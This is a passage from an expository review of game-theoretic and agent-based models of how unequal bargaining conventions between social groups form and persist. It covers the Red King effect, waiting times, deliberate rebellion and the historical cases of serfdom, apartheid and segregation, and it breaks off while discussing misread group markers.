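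In the 3/5/7 and 2/5/8 games, both groups move first toward Medium. High demands become rarer, which makes Medium more rewarding and moves the groups toward equal division. In the 4/5/6 game, they move first toward Low. Once 79% of each group demands Low, a Medium demand almost always succeeds and earns about 4.95, while a High demand earns about 4.76. These payoffs are so close that if members of one group happen to have met more Low demands than members of the other, High may already be their best reply. Equal division therefore has the smallest early advantage in the 4/5/6 game, even though its unequal split is the mildest of the three.

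Under replicator dynamics, two groups that both start with exactly a third of their members making each demand reach equal division in all three games. This holds even in the 4/5/6 game, where Medium overtakes Low after two rounds. As with the fractious state, only chance differences between the groups can produce a different outcome, and their effect depends on where the groups start.

Besides equal thirds, another start that favours neither type is the mix at which all three demands earn the same. In the 3/5/7 game, each demand earns 3 on average when about 43% of people demand Low, 17% Medium and 40% High. Axtell and colleagues started one of their single-type simulations with memories scattered around this point, and the agents reached equal division within 80 periods. The same point is much less stable with two types.

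Suppose that, by chance, three As in every hundred switch from Low to High and three Bs in every hundred switch from High to Low. If both groups started at equal thirds, Medium is still the best demand for both, earning As about 3.48 and Bs about 3.18, and they move to equal division. If they started at the 43/17/40 mixture of Low, Medium and High, As do best with High, which earns 3.21, and Bs do best with Low, which earns 3. Under replicator dynamics, this small difference grows until every A demands High and every B demands Low. A start that is neutral between the types can therefore still lead to an unequal convention after a small chance shift, if few people demand Medium.

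### Learning only from one's own profits

Agents in the original model remember what others demanded and work out which reply would have done best. In Weisbuch's version, they remember only how well their own demands have paid. Each agent keeps a score *J* for each of the three demands. After every game, the agent updates the score of the demand it has just made:

new *J* = (1 − γ) × old *J* + π

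Here π is the profit from that game, measured as a fraction of the pie, and γ is the rate at which the agent forgets. The scores of the other two demands shrink by the same factor and gain nothing. The agent then chooses its next demand by a logit rule, which gives demand *j* the probability

*P*(*j*) = exp(β*J*(*j*)) ÷ [exp(β*J*(Low)) + exp(β*J*(Medium)) + exp(β*J*(High))]

The agent picks almost at random when β is close to zero and nearly always picks the demand with the highest score when β is large. Weisbuch set β at 2 and γ at 0.05 for two groups of 100 agents and ran each simulation for 100,000 steps, or about 1,000 games per agent.

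With these settings, habits become very strong. The score of a demand that always succeeds rises towards its profit divided by γ, which is 6 for Low, 10 for Medium and 14 for High. An agent that has always received half, and whose other two scores have faded to zero, has a chance of about exp(−20), or two in a billion, of trying High next. For an agent that always demands Low, the chance is about six in a million. In the original simulations, agents made about 13% of their demands in error, however profitable their usual demand was.

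When one of Weisbuch's groups initially leaned toward High, it came to demand High while the other group demanded Low, and both kept those demands. He writes that such outcomes never emerge from unbiased random starts. He therefore thinks that learning strengthens and preserves discrimination that began in some other way, and he mentions wars and invasions, whose effects last long after they end.

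Three features of Weisbuch's study limit how far its results apply to the original model. The first is the learning rule. Weisbuch's agents never find out what a different demand would have earned, so they tend to settle on whichever demand they already favoured. They can get stuck in a state where everyone demands Low and 40% of the pie is wasted in every game. Agents who used best reply to memory would leave that state at once, because anyone who remembers only Low demands will ask for High. Under Weisbuch's rule, then, agents' demands depend more on their starting preferences and less on the other group's behaviour.

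The second is random error. Weisbuch never observed the original model's fractious state, and he suspects that the constant error rate produced it. He may be right, but unequal conventions can form without errors, as they did in LaCroix and O'Connor's error-free simulations, even when nobody had a fallback.

The third is the choice of starting points. For the two-group simulations, Weisbuch kept the first group's scores near 3 for every demand and varied the second group's scores from 0.4 to 6.4. This shows clearly how a bias in one group shapes the outcome, but it is a poor way to detect unequal conventions that arise only occasionally from neutral starts, because few of the starting points are neutral. If an unequal convention followed 5% of neutral starts, 20 runs from neutral starts would miss it more than a third of the time.

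Part of the dispute is about the word "emergence". Weisbuch objects that the phrase "emergence of classes" in the original paper's title suggests that classes appear in a previously egalitarian society. Axtell and colleagues use "emergent" to mean only that something arises from local interactions, and their agents start without any norm. Two groups with no convention can easily fall into an unequal one, but groups that already share equally would need a great many errors to do so.

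### How often neutral starts lead to inequity

Torsell's learning simulations give the clearest count of how often unequal splits arise, though for pairs of individuals rather than groups. When two selfish players divided 10 units by each demanding 2.5, 5 or 7.5, they settled on an equal split in about 82% of runs and on each of the two unequal splits in about 9%.

This probably overstates how often two large groups would end up unequal in the same game. Two individuals with random beliefs may start far apart, but the average beliefs of two groups of 50 will be much closer. LaCroix and O'Connor likewise found more equal division in large populations with long memories.

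The figure for pairs is higher in the 4/5/6 game. LaCroix and O'Connor simulate people who mix for 100 rounds and then settle down with one partner. Their comparison implies that about 15% of Bs would demand High if nobody had a better fallback. By symmetry, about 15% of As would too, so roughly three partnerships in ten would be unequal. The payoffs when the three demands are equally common also suggest more inequality, since Medium has less of an advantage in this game.

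Unequal conventions still form when people deal only with their neighbours. In *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices*, Poza, Santos and colleagues (2011) placed 100 agents of two types at random on a 10 by 10 grid. Each agent bargained with its eight neighbours, with a 1% error rate, and remembered ten demands from each type, which were random at the start. In 81% of 10,000 runs, all three relationships (one within each type and one between them) settled into equal division, an unequal convention or a fractious state within 30,000 periods. Every pattern that Axtell and colleagues reported also appeared on the grid.

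Poza and colleagues also changed the learning rule, so that agents reply only to the most frequent demand they remember. Unequal conventions appeared more often under this rule than under the original one. The opening round helps to explain why. If an agent's memories are random, Low, Medium and High are equally likely to be the most frequent, so a third of agents reply with each. Under the original rule, the same memories would lead 59% of agents to demand Medium. Agents that ignore how often they met the less common demands are easier to push away from equal division.

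Weisbuch's later work also weakens the claim that inequity never emerges. In *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity*, Weisbuch (2018) put the agents with profit scores on a 33 by 33 grid, gave each four neighbours, and drew all their starting scores from the same range. Even when the agents had no tags, patches of equal division formed beside patches where High and Low alternated in a chessboard pattern. When two tagged types occupied alternating squares, one type took more in some patches and the other took more elsewhere. Neighbouring agents thus reached unequal conventions from a neutral start, but neither type gained an advantage over the whole grid. A single convention covered most of the grid only when one type began with a preference for High and the other for Low.

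The shape of a network affects whether such patches can form. Three people who are all each other's neighbours form a triangle, and they cannot alternate between High and Low because two of them must make the same demand. Santos Martín, Poza and colleagues found in *Evolution of equity norms in small-world networks* that regular networks promote equal division, and Weisbuch explains this by the triangles that are common in the networks they studied. Triangles cannot occur in bargaining between two types, because every link joins an A to a B and two of any three people must belong to the same type. So a network that protects equal division among people who look alike may not protect it once they treat each other as types.

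Oliveira (2023), in *The emergence of social inequality*, found lasting inequality in a model without social types. He placed 120 agents in a ring, gave them equal wealth and had each bargain with its two neighbors. Each pair bargained over a pie equal to their combined wealth, and each agent could demand anything from a tenth of it to the whole. Agents learned from their own profits and gradually stopped experimenting. After the first 1,000 rounds, an agent's wealth also changed with how well it was doing.

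After 3,000 rounds, agents were using about 98% of the available resources, and almost everyone had between 0.4 and 1.5 times their starting wealth. These results held across 100 runs. An agent whose neighbours have both learned to ask for three tenths can safely ask for seven tenths, which gives the neighbours good reason to keep asking for three tenths. Since agents carry no markers, the inequality is between individuals, and the model can't test whether one type would come out ahead of another.

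Agents on Alexander and Skyrms's grid also had fixed neighbours, but unlike those on the ring, they nearly always ended up sharing equally. They copied the most successful agent nearby. Such copying breaks up an alternating pattern of High and Low, because agents who get the smaller share imitate those who get the larger one, and soon too many demand High. Oliveira's agents learn only from their own results, so one who earns a steady three tenths does not copy a richer neighbour.

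O'Connor writes that the basic two-type model in her 2019 book produces unfair outcomes "with high probability" under many reasonable conditions. The counts from neutral starts do not support expecting inequity in general. In Torsell's game more than four pairs in five shared equally, and even in the 4/5/6 game about seven in ten would. But if each of many resources or occasions has its own convention, a two or three in ten chance of an unequal one would still produce a good deal of inequity.

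### Which convention lasts longest

Equal division is harder to upset once it exists. Suppose two groups follow a convention. The table shows how many members of one group must make the same mistake before the other group would earn more by changing its demand, assuming fallbacks are zero.

| Game | Mistakes that upset equal division | Mistakes that upset an unequal convention |
|---|---|---|
| 4/5/6 | 20% | 17% |
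| 3/5/7 | 40% | 29% |
| 2/5/8 | 60% | 25% |

Equal division is most easily overturned by people who demand High by mistake, because once enough of them do, Low becomes the better reply. In the 4/5/6 and 3/5/7 games, an unequal convention is most easily overturned by members of the disadvantaged group who demand Medium by mistake. In the 2/5/8 game, it is most easily overturned by members of the advantaged group who demand Low by mistake. If a quarter of them do, demanding High earns the disadvantaged group 8 × 0.25 = 2, as much as its usual demand of Low.

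When errors are rare, these differences determine the long-run outcome. Axtell and colleagues proved that when two equal groups play the 3/5/7 game, the only stochastically stable state is equal division both between and within the groups. The proof assumes that memories are long and that the population is large relative to memory length.

The table also suggests that extreme inequity is less secure, relative to equal division, than mild inequity. Similarly, when Weisbuch widened the gap on the grid until Low was worth less than a quarter of the pie, the patches of High and Low disappeared and everyone demanded half. In the 4/5/6 game, by contrast, equal division is only slightly more secure than an inequity that gives the disadvantaged group 4 instead of 5.

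### How long the wait is

Axtell and colleagues measured waiting times in their model with a single type. In that model, errors are the only way out of a fractious state. An agent who has met only Low and High demands never does best by demanding Medium, or half, because Medium and High both succeed only against Low, and High earns more. Some agents must therefore demand Medium by mistake, often enough that it becomes the best reply for others.

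In a population of 10 agents with an error rate of 10%, moving from a fractious state to equal division took more than 100,000 periods on average when agents remembered 13 encounters, and about a million when they remembered 18. The wait grew exponentially with both memory length and the number of agents. Each agent bargains about once per period, so if people bargain once a day, a period is about a day.

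| Event | Periods | At one bargain a day |
|---|---|---|
| An unequal convention forms (two runs, 100 agents) | 225 and 260 | 7 to 9 months |
| A fractious state ends (10 agents, memory 13) | Over 100,000 | Over 270 years |
| A fractious state ends (10 agents, memory 18) | About 1 million | About 2,700 years |
| A fractious state that was still in place when the simulation stopped | Over 1 billion | Over 2.7 million years |

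Unequal conventions between types last even longer. Axtell and colleagues considered a case with 10 agents of each type, a memory of 10 and an error rate of 10%, which should have made it easy to escape such conventions. Their fractious populations had needed only about 1,000 periods to reach equal division under favourable settings, but the class-like states broke down so rarely that Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure how long they lasted and left the expected duration as an open problem.

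The waits are so long because an agent rarely remembers enough mistaken demands to change its own. Suppose every A demands High from Bs, and the Bs demand Low except when they make errors. An A will switch to Medium if at least 3 of its last 10 opponents demanded Medium. At an error rate of 10%, a B mistakenly demands Medium one time in 30, so an A remembers 3 or more Medium demands about 0.4% of the time. If the A remembers 20 encounters, it needs 6 Medium demands among them, which happens only about 0.004% of the time, or about 100 times less often.

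A single A who switches has little effect. The Bs will go on demanding Low until they remember fewer than 40% of As demanding High, so most of the As have to switch at around the same time. Each additional A who has to switch makes this less likely, so the change takes longer in larger populations. The As do not have to switch entirely by coincidence, since every A who asks for half gives some Bs a reason to do the same. But until enough have done so, new memories of the usual behaviour keep replacing memories of the exceptions.

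Axtell and colleagues had to simulate these waits because the model is too large to solve directly. Even if the order of memories is ignored, an agent with a memory of 10 has 66 possible combinations of Low, Medium and High, so ten agents have 66^10, or about 1.6 billion billion. Their mathematical methods can still identify the state in which the process spends nearly all its time as errors become very rare, but not how soon it gets there.

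### The long run and human time

The proof of stochastic stability applies to the limit in which errors become ever rarer and time is unlimited. As errors become rarer, the process spends a larger share of its time at equal division in the long run, but it also takes longer to get there from anywhere else. The result therefore becomes less useful for predicting what a society will be doing after a few hundred years.

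Physicists call this broken ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if it eventually visits all its possible states and its long-run behavior doesn't depend on where it began. Ergodicity is broken, for practical purposes, if this would take far longer than anyone will watch. Axtell and colleagues reason that if the chance of leaving a state in any period is *R*, the chance that a society leaves it within *T* periods is about *T* × *R*, as long as *T* is much shorter than the expected time to leave. With a memory of 18 in the example above, *R* is about one in a million, so a society in which everyone bargains 1,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of escaping from the fractious state.

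Weisbuch's "permanent" conventions are permanent in the same practical sense. His logit rule makes deviations extremely unlikely but never impossible, and he observed about 1,000 games per agent in the two-type simulations. On the grid, for moderate values of β, patches of High and Low that survived 200,000 games per agent often gave way to equal division when he extended the runs to 2 million or 20 million. For comparison, a person who played once a day for 80 years would play 29,200 games. Weisbuch concluded that equal division is the most stable outcome and that the population would reach it if the game went on forever.

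The two models therefore agree more about duration than their descriptions suggest. In both, equal division becomes the convention if people play for long enough, but an unequal convention that forms early can last longer than a human lifetime. Within a lifetime, how a society divides resources depends mostly on how it started and what happened in its first few hundred encounters.

Several features of real societies could shorten the wait. Short memories do so in both models, because agents then need fewer unusual encounters before they change their behaviour. Axtell and colleagues also point out that waits can be much shorter if people deal mainly with a few neighbours, since a small neighbourhood can switch without the rest of the population.

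Local ties can also preserve old conventions. Poza and colleagues examined the runs that had not settled into a single pattern within each separate cluster of agents. Many contained groups of same-type agents with many links among themselves and few to outsiders, and neighbouring groups often followed different conventions. Agents on the border dealt with both groups and kept changing their demands, which stopped either convention from spreading. About 92% of agents in these runs either behaved like the rest of their group or were on such a border. Equal division may thus be easier to establish in a neighbourhood than in a whole society, but harder to spread from there.

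All these waiting times are based on the assumption that people depart from a convention only by accident and independently of one another, not by agreeing to hold out together.

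## How group size changes who gets less

Most of the models so far have two groups of equal size. Two theories predict that group size alone affects who gets less, even when members of both groups have the same ability and the same fallback. The first is based on how fast people learn, and in its best-known cases the smaller group gets less. In the second, some people deliberately break a convention, which puts the larger group at a disadvantage.

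### Why minorities learn faster

Suppose 20% of a population belongs to a minority and people meet at random. Minority members then have about 80% of their encounters with the majority, while majority members have only about 20% of theirs with the minority. Minority members therefore learn how to deal with the other group about four times as fast as majority members do.

Learning faster can be a disadvantage. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed in 2003 that when two species benefit from each other, the slower-evolving one can come out ahead. They called this the Red King effect, because biologists had long assumed that the faster-evolving species would do better and had named that idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, explains the Red King effect with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other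 and each hopes the other will swerve. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve. A slow learner similarly leaves the other side to adjust, but without having planned it.

Bruner found that group size can change who gets less in a model of human bargaining. People in the model copy successful members of their own type, and success depends on their earnings from all encounters. How someone treats a group they rarely meet has little effect on their success, so those habits change slowly.

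In the 4/5/6 game with a 20% minority, if a third of each group starts with each demand, Low is the best demand against the other group, earning 4 on average. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone earns 5 from each meeting with their own type. A minority member who demands Low from the majority then averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2, compared with 3.49 for the minority as a whole. A majority member who demands Low from the minority averages 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.8, compared with 4.62 for the majority as a whole. In one round of replicator dynamics, Low therefore rises from 33.3% to 40.1% of the minority but only to 34.6% of the majority.

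The minority thus moves towards Low while the majority hardly changes. High becomes the majority's best demand once more than two thirds of the minority demand Low and the minority's Low demanders outnumber its Medium demanders by more than five to one.

Some starting mixtures lead to other outcomes. When Bruner drew the starting mixtures at random and made the groups equal in size, nearly 60% of runs ended in equal division, and the remaining runs were split evenly between the two unequal conventions. When the minority was 1% of the population, about 62% of runs ended with the minority demanding Low, and fewer than 7% ended with the majority demanding Low.

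Minority members who mostly met their own type were no less likely to face this convention, but they suffered from it less often. With a 25% minority, the effect also held when people sometimes mistook each other's type, as long as they identified it correctly more than 95% of the time.

The effect disappeared under a rule that let the same fraction of each group switch to its best reply each period, because both groups then adjusted equally fast. Under best reply to memory, by contrast, people learn only from encounters, and a minority's memories of the majority fill up sooner.

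### When quick learning helps

O'Connor tested the idea with best reply to memory, using populations of 10, 20 and 100 agents and majorities of up to 90%. The agents started with no memories and chose their first demands at random. The larger group was more likely to get the larger share when Low was worth 3, 4 or 4.5 out of 10, but the smaller group was more likely to get it when Low was worth 1 or 2.

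The effect reverses because the better early demand depends on the value of a Low demand, *L*. Against people who demand Low, Medium and High equally often, a Low demand always earns *L*, while a High demand earns 10 − *L* a third of the time. Low therefore earns more on average than High when *L* is more than (10 − *L*)/3, or above 2.5. Below 2.5, the quick learners are more likely to start by demanding High, and the slower group then learns to demand Low.

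Medium does better than either Low or High in the 3/5/7 and 2/5/8 games, which limits the effect there. But agents whose few memories happen to make another demand look better than Medium mostly choose Low in the 3/5/7 game and High in the 2/5/8 game, so the minority first moves in opposite directions in the two games.

The effect that favors the larger group can be stronger than the one that favors the minority. In the game with demands of 4.5, 5 and 5.5, O'Connor found settings where the larger group was almost certain to end up demanding High. In the 2/5/8 game, equal division remained the most common outcome whatever the group sizes, so the minority's advantage was small. It was also small when people could demand any of nine amounts, from 10% to 90% of the resource.

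Bruner found a stronger advantage for minorities in a game where two people want to meet but prefer different places. When one group made up 5% of the population, more than 64% of runs ended with members of the two groups always meeting at the smaller group's favourite place.

### Caution, suspicion and old habits

Minorities do worse if people are risk-averse. O'Connor modelled risk aversion by valuing a share *x* at 3 × ln(*x* + 1), so that each extra unit was worth less than the last. The table shows how this changes the average payoffs in the 2/5/8 game when the other group demands Low, Medium and High equally often.

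| How people value their share | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff equals share | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| Risk-averse | 3.30 | 3.58 | 2.20 |

Low now does better than High, and almost as well as Medium. In O'Connor's simulations, the minority's advantage became a disadvantage in both this game and the game with nine demands. She cites survey evidence that people with more assets are less averse to risk. If so, the effect is more likely to harm a poor minority than a rich one.

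Suspicion of outsiders has a similar effect. O'Connor modelled it, as in her work with LaCroix, as a chance of starting with a High demand. In the 3/5/7 game, with 18 majority members and two minority members, the majority came to demand High in about 85% of runs when suspicion was strong, compared with 20% without it. The two minority members met suspicious strangers at once and adapted, while the majority had little experience of the minority and kept their initial demands for longer. A minority of two is extreme, so the size of this increase may not hold for larger groups.

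The minority also did worse if some people arrived with a convention from elsewhere, under which the majority demands High and the minority Low. O'Connor suggests this could have happened when women entered law, or when black academics entered largely white fields. Women make up about half of most societies, so the effect cannot easily explain their position in general, but it could matter in places they entered as a small minority.

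Group size can matter even when people do not mix at random. O'Connor reports a model she built with Hannah Rubin in which people bargain only with those they are linked to in a network. Each link between the groups joins one member of each, so if the minority is a quarter the size of the majority, its members have on average four times as many links to the other group as majority members do. The minority again ended up with less when Low was worth more than 3. Whether any of this happens outside the models is disputed, and Feiten (2023), in *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, doubts that the arguments for the models provide strong support.

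### When bargaining can turn into a fight

In the Nash demand game, people who ask for too much lose the deal. Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, asked what happens if they also hurt each other. They simulated 200 agents in two groups playing the hawk-dove game over a prize worth 10. Two doves share the prize, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks split the prize minus the cost of a fight. Each agent made the best reply to all it remembered of the other group's play.

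Suppose everyone starts by playing hawk half the time. If a fight costs 50, a hawk earns 10 against a dove and loses 20 against another hawk, for an average of −5, while a dove averages 2.5. Members of the minority learn this first and become doves, so the majority can play hawk. If a fight costs only 12.5, a hawk averages about 4.4, more than a dove's 2.5, and members of the minority become hawks. If a fight costs 20, twice the value of the prize, neither group has an advantage.

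The outcome also depends on how people treat strangers before they have any experience of the other group. The table shows which group usually won.

| How people open | Costly fights (over 20) | Cheap fights (under 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk half the time | Majority | Minority |
| Always hawk | Majority | Majority, except at the lowest cost |
| Always dove | Minority, except at the highest cost | Minority |
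| Best reply to an expected half hawks | Minority, except at the highest cost | Majority, except at the lowest cost |

The last row shows the opposite result from the first, although in both cases people start from an even chance of hawk and dove. When fights are costly, people who expect half of strangers to be hawks start by playing dove. The minority quickly learns that the majority is playing dove and begins to exploit it. So we cannot predict the Red King effect from group sizes and payoffs alone.

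Amadae and Watts also found that each group does better if it opens more aggressively while the other group's behaviour stays the same. If both become more aggressive by the same amount, the majority tends to gain more. They suggest this could have rewarded hostility towards outsiders over long periods.

### Longer memories and better information

One side might also react faster than the other for reasons besides group size. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models how research fields settle on rules for ordering authors' names, and in that model the sides adapt at different speeds because they have different stakes in the joint work. Unequal information can have the same effect, as Young showed in the model that leads to Nash's division when both sides are equally well informed.

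Suppose again that demands move in steps of 0.1 and nobody has a fallback, and that each A samples 200 past demands while each B samples 100. Members of either group then abandon equal division once about 2% of the demands they sample are slightly above an equal share. That takes four such demands for an A but only two for a B, so Bs are easier to push into accepting less. The two groups are equally hard to push when As get about 6.7 and Bs 3.3, since it then takes three higher demands to move either. In the long run, therefore, the groups split the resource in proportion to their sample sizes.

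If people within a group have different amounts of information, the least informed member determines how well the whole group does, because a convention starts to break down with that member. Gallo (2020), in *Communication Networks in Markets*, found a similar result for buyers and sellers who hear about past deals through their contacts. Everyone gets the same deal whatever their position in the network, and the deal depends on the least connected people. Groups do better if they have many connections and spread them evenly.

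Gallo tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment with four networks, and O'Connor reports that groups with fewer connections did worse on average. In an earlier draft, *Bargaining and social structure* (2011), Gallo also found the predictions consistent with a gap between the prices that Asian and white buyers paid at New York's wholesale fish market. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the price gap could have other causes.

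### Breaking a convention on purpose

The second theory changes the assumption about how people depart from a convention. The waiting times in the previous section rest on the assumption that people do so by accident and in any direction. *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2009) instead assumes that people who break a convention make only demands that would benefit them if enough others joined in, as workers do when they strike for higher wages.

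Large groups are then at a disadvantage because a small group is much more likely to reach the fraction of rebels needed for change by chance. Suppose change requires 30% of a group to rebel at the same time, and each member independently has a 10% chance of rebelling. At least 3 members of a group of 10 will rebel about 7% of the time, while at least 12 members of a group of 40 will rebel only about 0.04% of the time.

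In the Nash demand game with finely spaced demands and no fallbacks, Naidu and colleagues' result implies that the two groups' shares end up inversely proportional to their sizes. A 20% minority would get 8 units out of 10 in the very long run. Whether people deviate deliberately or at random makes no difference in this game, because asking for slightly more than usual is the easiest way to upset a convention in either case.

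In the contract game, two people must name the same contract or both get nothing. Here it matters whether people depart from the usual contract by mistake or on purpose. When departures are random errors, change comes from the people who stand to lose by it. For example, employers who mistakenly offer generous terms can lead workers to insist on them. When departures are deliberate, change comes from the people who would gain.

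Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) used this in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* to explain how a small elite could keep an arrangement that is unequal and wasteful. Their model has two contracts. Suppose the equal one gives 5 to each side, and the unequal one gives 6 to a rich person and 2 to a poor one, wasting 2 units. Suppose also that there are 10 rich people and 40 poor ones, and that everyone normally makes the best reply to what the other group as a whole is doing. The table shows how many people must deviate at once before the other group follows.

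| Change | Poor people needed | Rich people needed |
|---|---|---|
| From the unequal contract to the equal one | 22 of 40 | 3 of 10 |
| From the equal contract to the unequal one | 19 of 40 | 8 of 10 |

If deviations are random, the easiest way out of the unequal contract is for 3 rich people to offer equal terms by mistake. Leaving the equal contract takes at least 8 deviations, so the equal contract is stochastically stable. If people deviate only in their own interest, rich people no longer offer equal terms by mistake, so leaving the unequal contract takes 22 poor people, while leaving the equal one takes 8 rich people. The unequal contract is then stochastically stable, even though it is wasteful.

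This can happen even when people are not perfectly deliberate. In the model, with a small probability ε they make a deviation that would help their group, and with probability ε^ι they make one that would harm it. When ι is 1, both are equally likely, and a larger ι means deviations are more intentional. In the example, the unequal contract is stochastically stable if ι is above 2.5 and the poor outnumber the rich by more than about 1.3 to 1. At ι = 2.5, people who make helpful deviations 10% of the time make harmful ones about 0.3% of the time.

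The required majority depends on how wasteful the inequality is. If the unequal contract gave 7 and 3, with no waste, the poor would have to outnumber the rich by only about 7%.

Relationships between rich and poor are often local, which can also help the elite. In the simplest network that Hwang and colleagues study, each poor person deals with two rich people, and each rich person deals with two villages. With villages of 4 people and the same payoffs, two neighbouring rich people can establish the unequal contract in one village by insisting on it. The contract then spreads to one more village each time another rich person joins them. Ending the unequal contract in any village takes at least 5 poor people who deal with the same rich person.

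The elite can have this advantage even if the groups are equally large, provided it sees more of what the other side does. Hwang and colleagues give the example of men who meet in public and hear about many households, while women at home know about few. A few women who refuse the usual terms then have little effect on men in general, but a few demanding men can make the women who know of them give in. In the published version, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2024) also apply the model to wages and find that a convention of low pay set by powerful employers can withstand workers' attempts to change it.

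### Serfdom, apartheid and segregation

Hwang and colleagues illustrate their theory with three historical changes that began before any law required them. One was the end of English serfdom, which had lasted for centuries but disappeared between about 1350 and 1450 without being formally abolished. The Black Death of 1349 had killed up to half the population in some areas. At Holywell-cum-Needingworth, tenants refused to perform labour services in 191 recorded cases between 1353 and 1403, up from 21 between 1288 and 1339. In the model, a smaller peasantry is more likely to produce enough refusals at once. Labour also became scarcer, which improved the peasants' alternatives, so their smaller numbers were not the only factor in their favour.

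Strikes in Durban in 1973 and the Soweto uprising of 1976 came well before South Africa's constitutional negotiations of the 1990s. The black share of manufacturing production workers rose sharply between 1974 and 1980. Hwang and colleagues argue that employers were already abandoning parts of apartheid because they were no longer profitable.

In the American South, white citizens in over 100 cities desegregated lunch counters within a year of the first sit-in in 1960, before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A town might have integrated hotels but segregated motels, much like the mixtures of local conventions in the network model.

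The South African case fits the theory's small elite and large subordinate group. The American case fits less well, since black Southerners were a large minority of the region's population. Hwang and colleagues address this by including in their measure of size how rarely a group's members deviate, so a group with little capacity to protest counts as large. This makes the theory more flexible but harder to test.

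The cases also cast doubt on the assumption that people rebel independently. Trade unions, churches and civil rights organisations helped people act together, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real rebellions are probably correlated. A group that can organise does not have to wait for 22 of its 40 members to rebel by coincidence, and being large may become an advantage.

### When rebelling costs the poor less

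The models above also assume that people are equally likely to rebel however much they have to lose. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* instead combines deliberate rebellion with a logit rule, under which people rebel less often when they have more to lose. In the contract game, someone who rebels alone gives up their whole usual payoff, so a person who usually gets 2 rebels more often than a person who usually gets 8.

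When the possible contracts are close together, about half of either group must ask for slightly better terms before the other group accepts them. Both sides therefore need nearly the same number of these rebels, so how long a convention lasts depends on how often people rebel. An equal split lasts longest because it gives the poorer side as much to lose as possible.

The paper also reports an experiment with 100 subjects in five sessions. In each session, two groups of 10 played a contract game for 200 periods without knowing the other group's payoffs. More than 90% of their choices were best replies. Of the other 1,012 choices, 844 (83%) asked for more than the best reply would have given, as expected if people deviate deliberately. People also deviated less often when their best reply paid more. Both findings support the assumptions behind the equal split, but only one of the five sessions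 settled on it, and 200 periods are too few to show the long-run outcome.

The result also holds only for groups of equal size. If one group were four times as large, four times as many of its members would have to rebel, and the same reasoning would favour the smaller group. A cost to rebelling therefore pushes towards equality between a rich group and a poor one, but does not remove the larger group's disadvantage.

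### How conventions form and how they fall

The Red King effect mainly concerns which convention two groups reach first, while the theory of deliberate resistance concerns which convention survives rebellion. A minority could therefore be more likely than a majority to end up in a bad convention, but also more likely to escape it. In the 3/5/7 game, 29% of the disadvantaged group must demand Medium to overturn an unequal convention. In a population of 100, that means 6 people if the disadvantaged are a minority of 20, but 23 if they are a majority of 80. A convention under which a small elite exploits a large majority should be less likely to arise, at least when Low is worth 3 or more, but harder to overturn. Apartheid began with conquest, not with two groups of strangers learning how to bargain, so the Red King effect explains little about its origin.

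The theories conflict about the long run. O'Connor also ran simulations in which agents made random errors 10% of the time, so that populations could move between conventions. When Low was worth 4.5, the majority still spent more time demanding High than the minority did. Naidu and colleagues' result would instead favour the minority.

Much of this difference probably comes from what people can observe. In the models of deliberate resistance, everyone responds to what the whole other group is doing, so a few rebels in a small group can influence the entire majority. O'Connor's agents know only about their own encounters, so a rebel in a small minority has to change the minds of majority members one at a time, most of whom rarely meet anyone from the minority. A minority's refusals are therefore more likely to change a convention if news of them spreads beyond the people involved.

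## What the result assumes about categories, learning and contribution

O'Connor lists four assumptions about categories in models of unequal conventions: the categories already exist, there are two of them, everyone recognises them easily, and nobody can switch. In many of the models, people also copy only their own type, divide a resource that nobody had to produce, and bargain with whomever they meet. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions one at a time and found that unequal conventions cannot last without some of them.

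### When people can change their marker

Suppose As demand 7 from Bs, Bs accept 3, and members of the same type split equally. A B then gets 3 from each A and 5 from each B. A B who could pass for an A and bargain like one would get 5 from As and 7 from Bs, 2 units more at every meeting. A B who changes only the marker and keeps the old demands still gets 3 and 5, leaving 2 units unclaimed each time. But once a few Bs have changed both their marker and their demands, other Bs have reason to copy them. When nobody has the B marker, there is nobody to demand 7 from, and the population bargains as a single group.

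In 2021, Mihaela Popa and colleagues simulated bargaining between groups whose members could change their tags. *On the Stability of Racial Capitalism* (Kofi Bright, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) reports that equal division was almost certain to emerge when agents could copy both the demands and the tags of successful members of their group, even if one group had a better fallback. Popa and colleagues then let only one group change tags. When only the weaker group could, its members adopted the powerful group's tag, which prevented discrimination. When only the powerful group could, it often adopted a distinctive tag and exploited the other group.

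Kofi Bright and colleagues found that even rare switching between groups can greatly reduce or eliminate discrimination. Their agents carry tags that mark their group, and they demand a third, a half or two thirds of the resource. In each round everyone bargains with everyone else, and each agent may then copy a more successful member of its own group, with a probability that rises with the gap in their payoffs. When tags were fixed, unequal treatment arose even if neither group had a better fallback. It became much rarer when each agent had a one in a thousand chance per round of picking a new tag and new demands at random, and rarer still when successful tags could spread by copying. In another version, agents copied someone from the other group, including their tag, 1% of the time, and discrimination between tags disappeared.

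Some of those populations ended up in a fractious state in which everyone carried the same tag, but the original members of the powerful group all demanded High and everyone else demanded Low. If the groups are equally large and nobody has a fallback, neither group does better, because High succeeds in half of all meetings and both demands average a third of the resource.

The powerful group earned more from the weaker one when tags were fixed, so it has a reason to keep them fixed. Kofi Bright and colleagues point to sumptuary laws, which European-controlled colonies used to stop people of dominated races from wearing jewellery and clothes associated with the more privileged. Their agents can give up a tag without penalty, though, whereas many people would not abandon a religion or an accent for a better bargain, and hardly anyone can change their skin colour. The models therefore explain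 why a convention needs a marker that is hard to change, but they don't show that people would give up every marker they easily could.

### When markers are hard to read

Popa and colleagues also let agents misread each other's tags, and unequal conventions became less likely as the tags became less informative. A calculation for the 3/5/7 game shows why, and that it matters whose tags agents misread.

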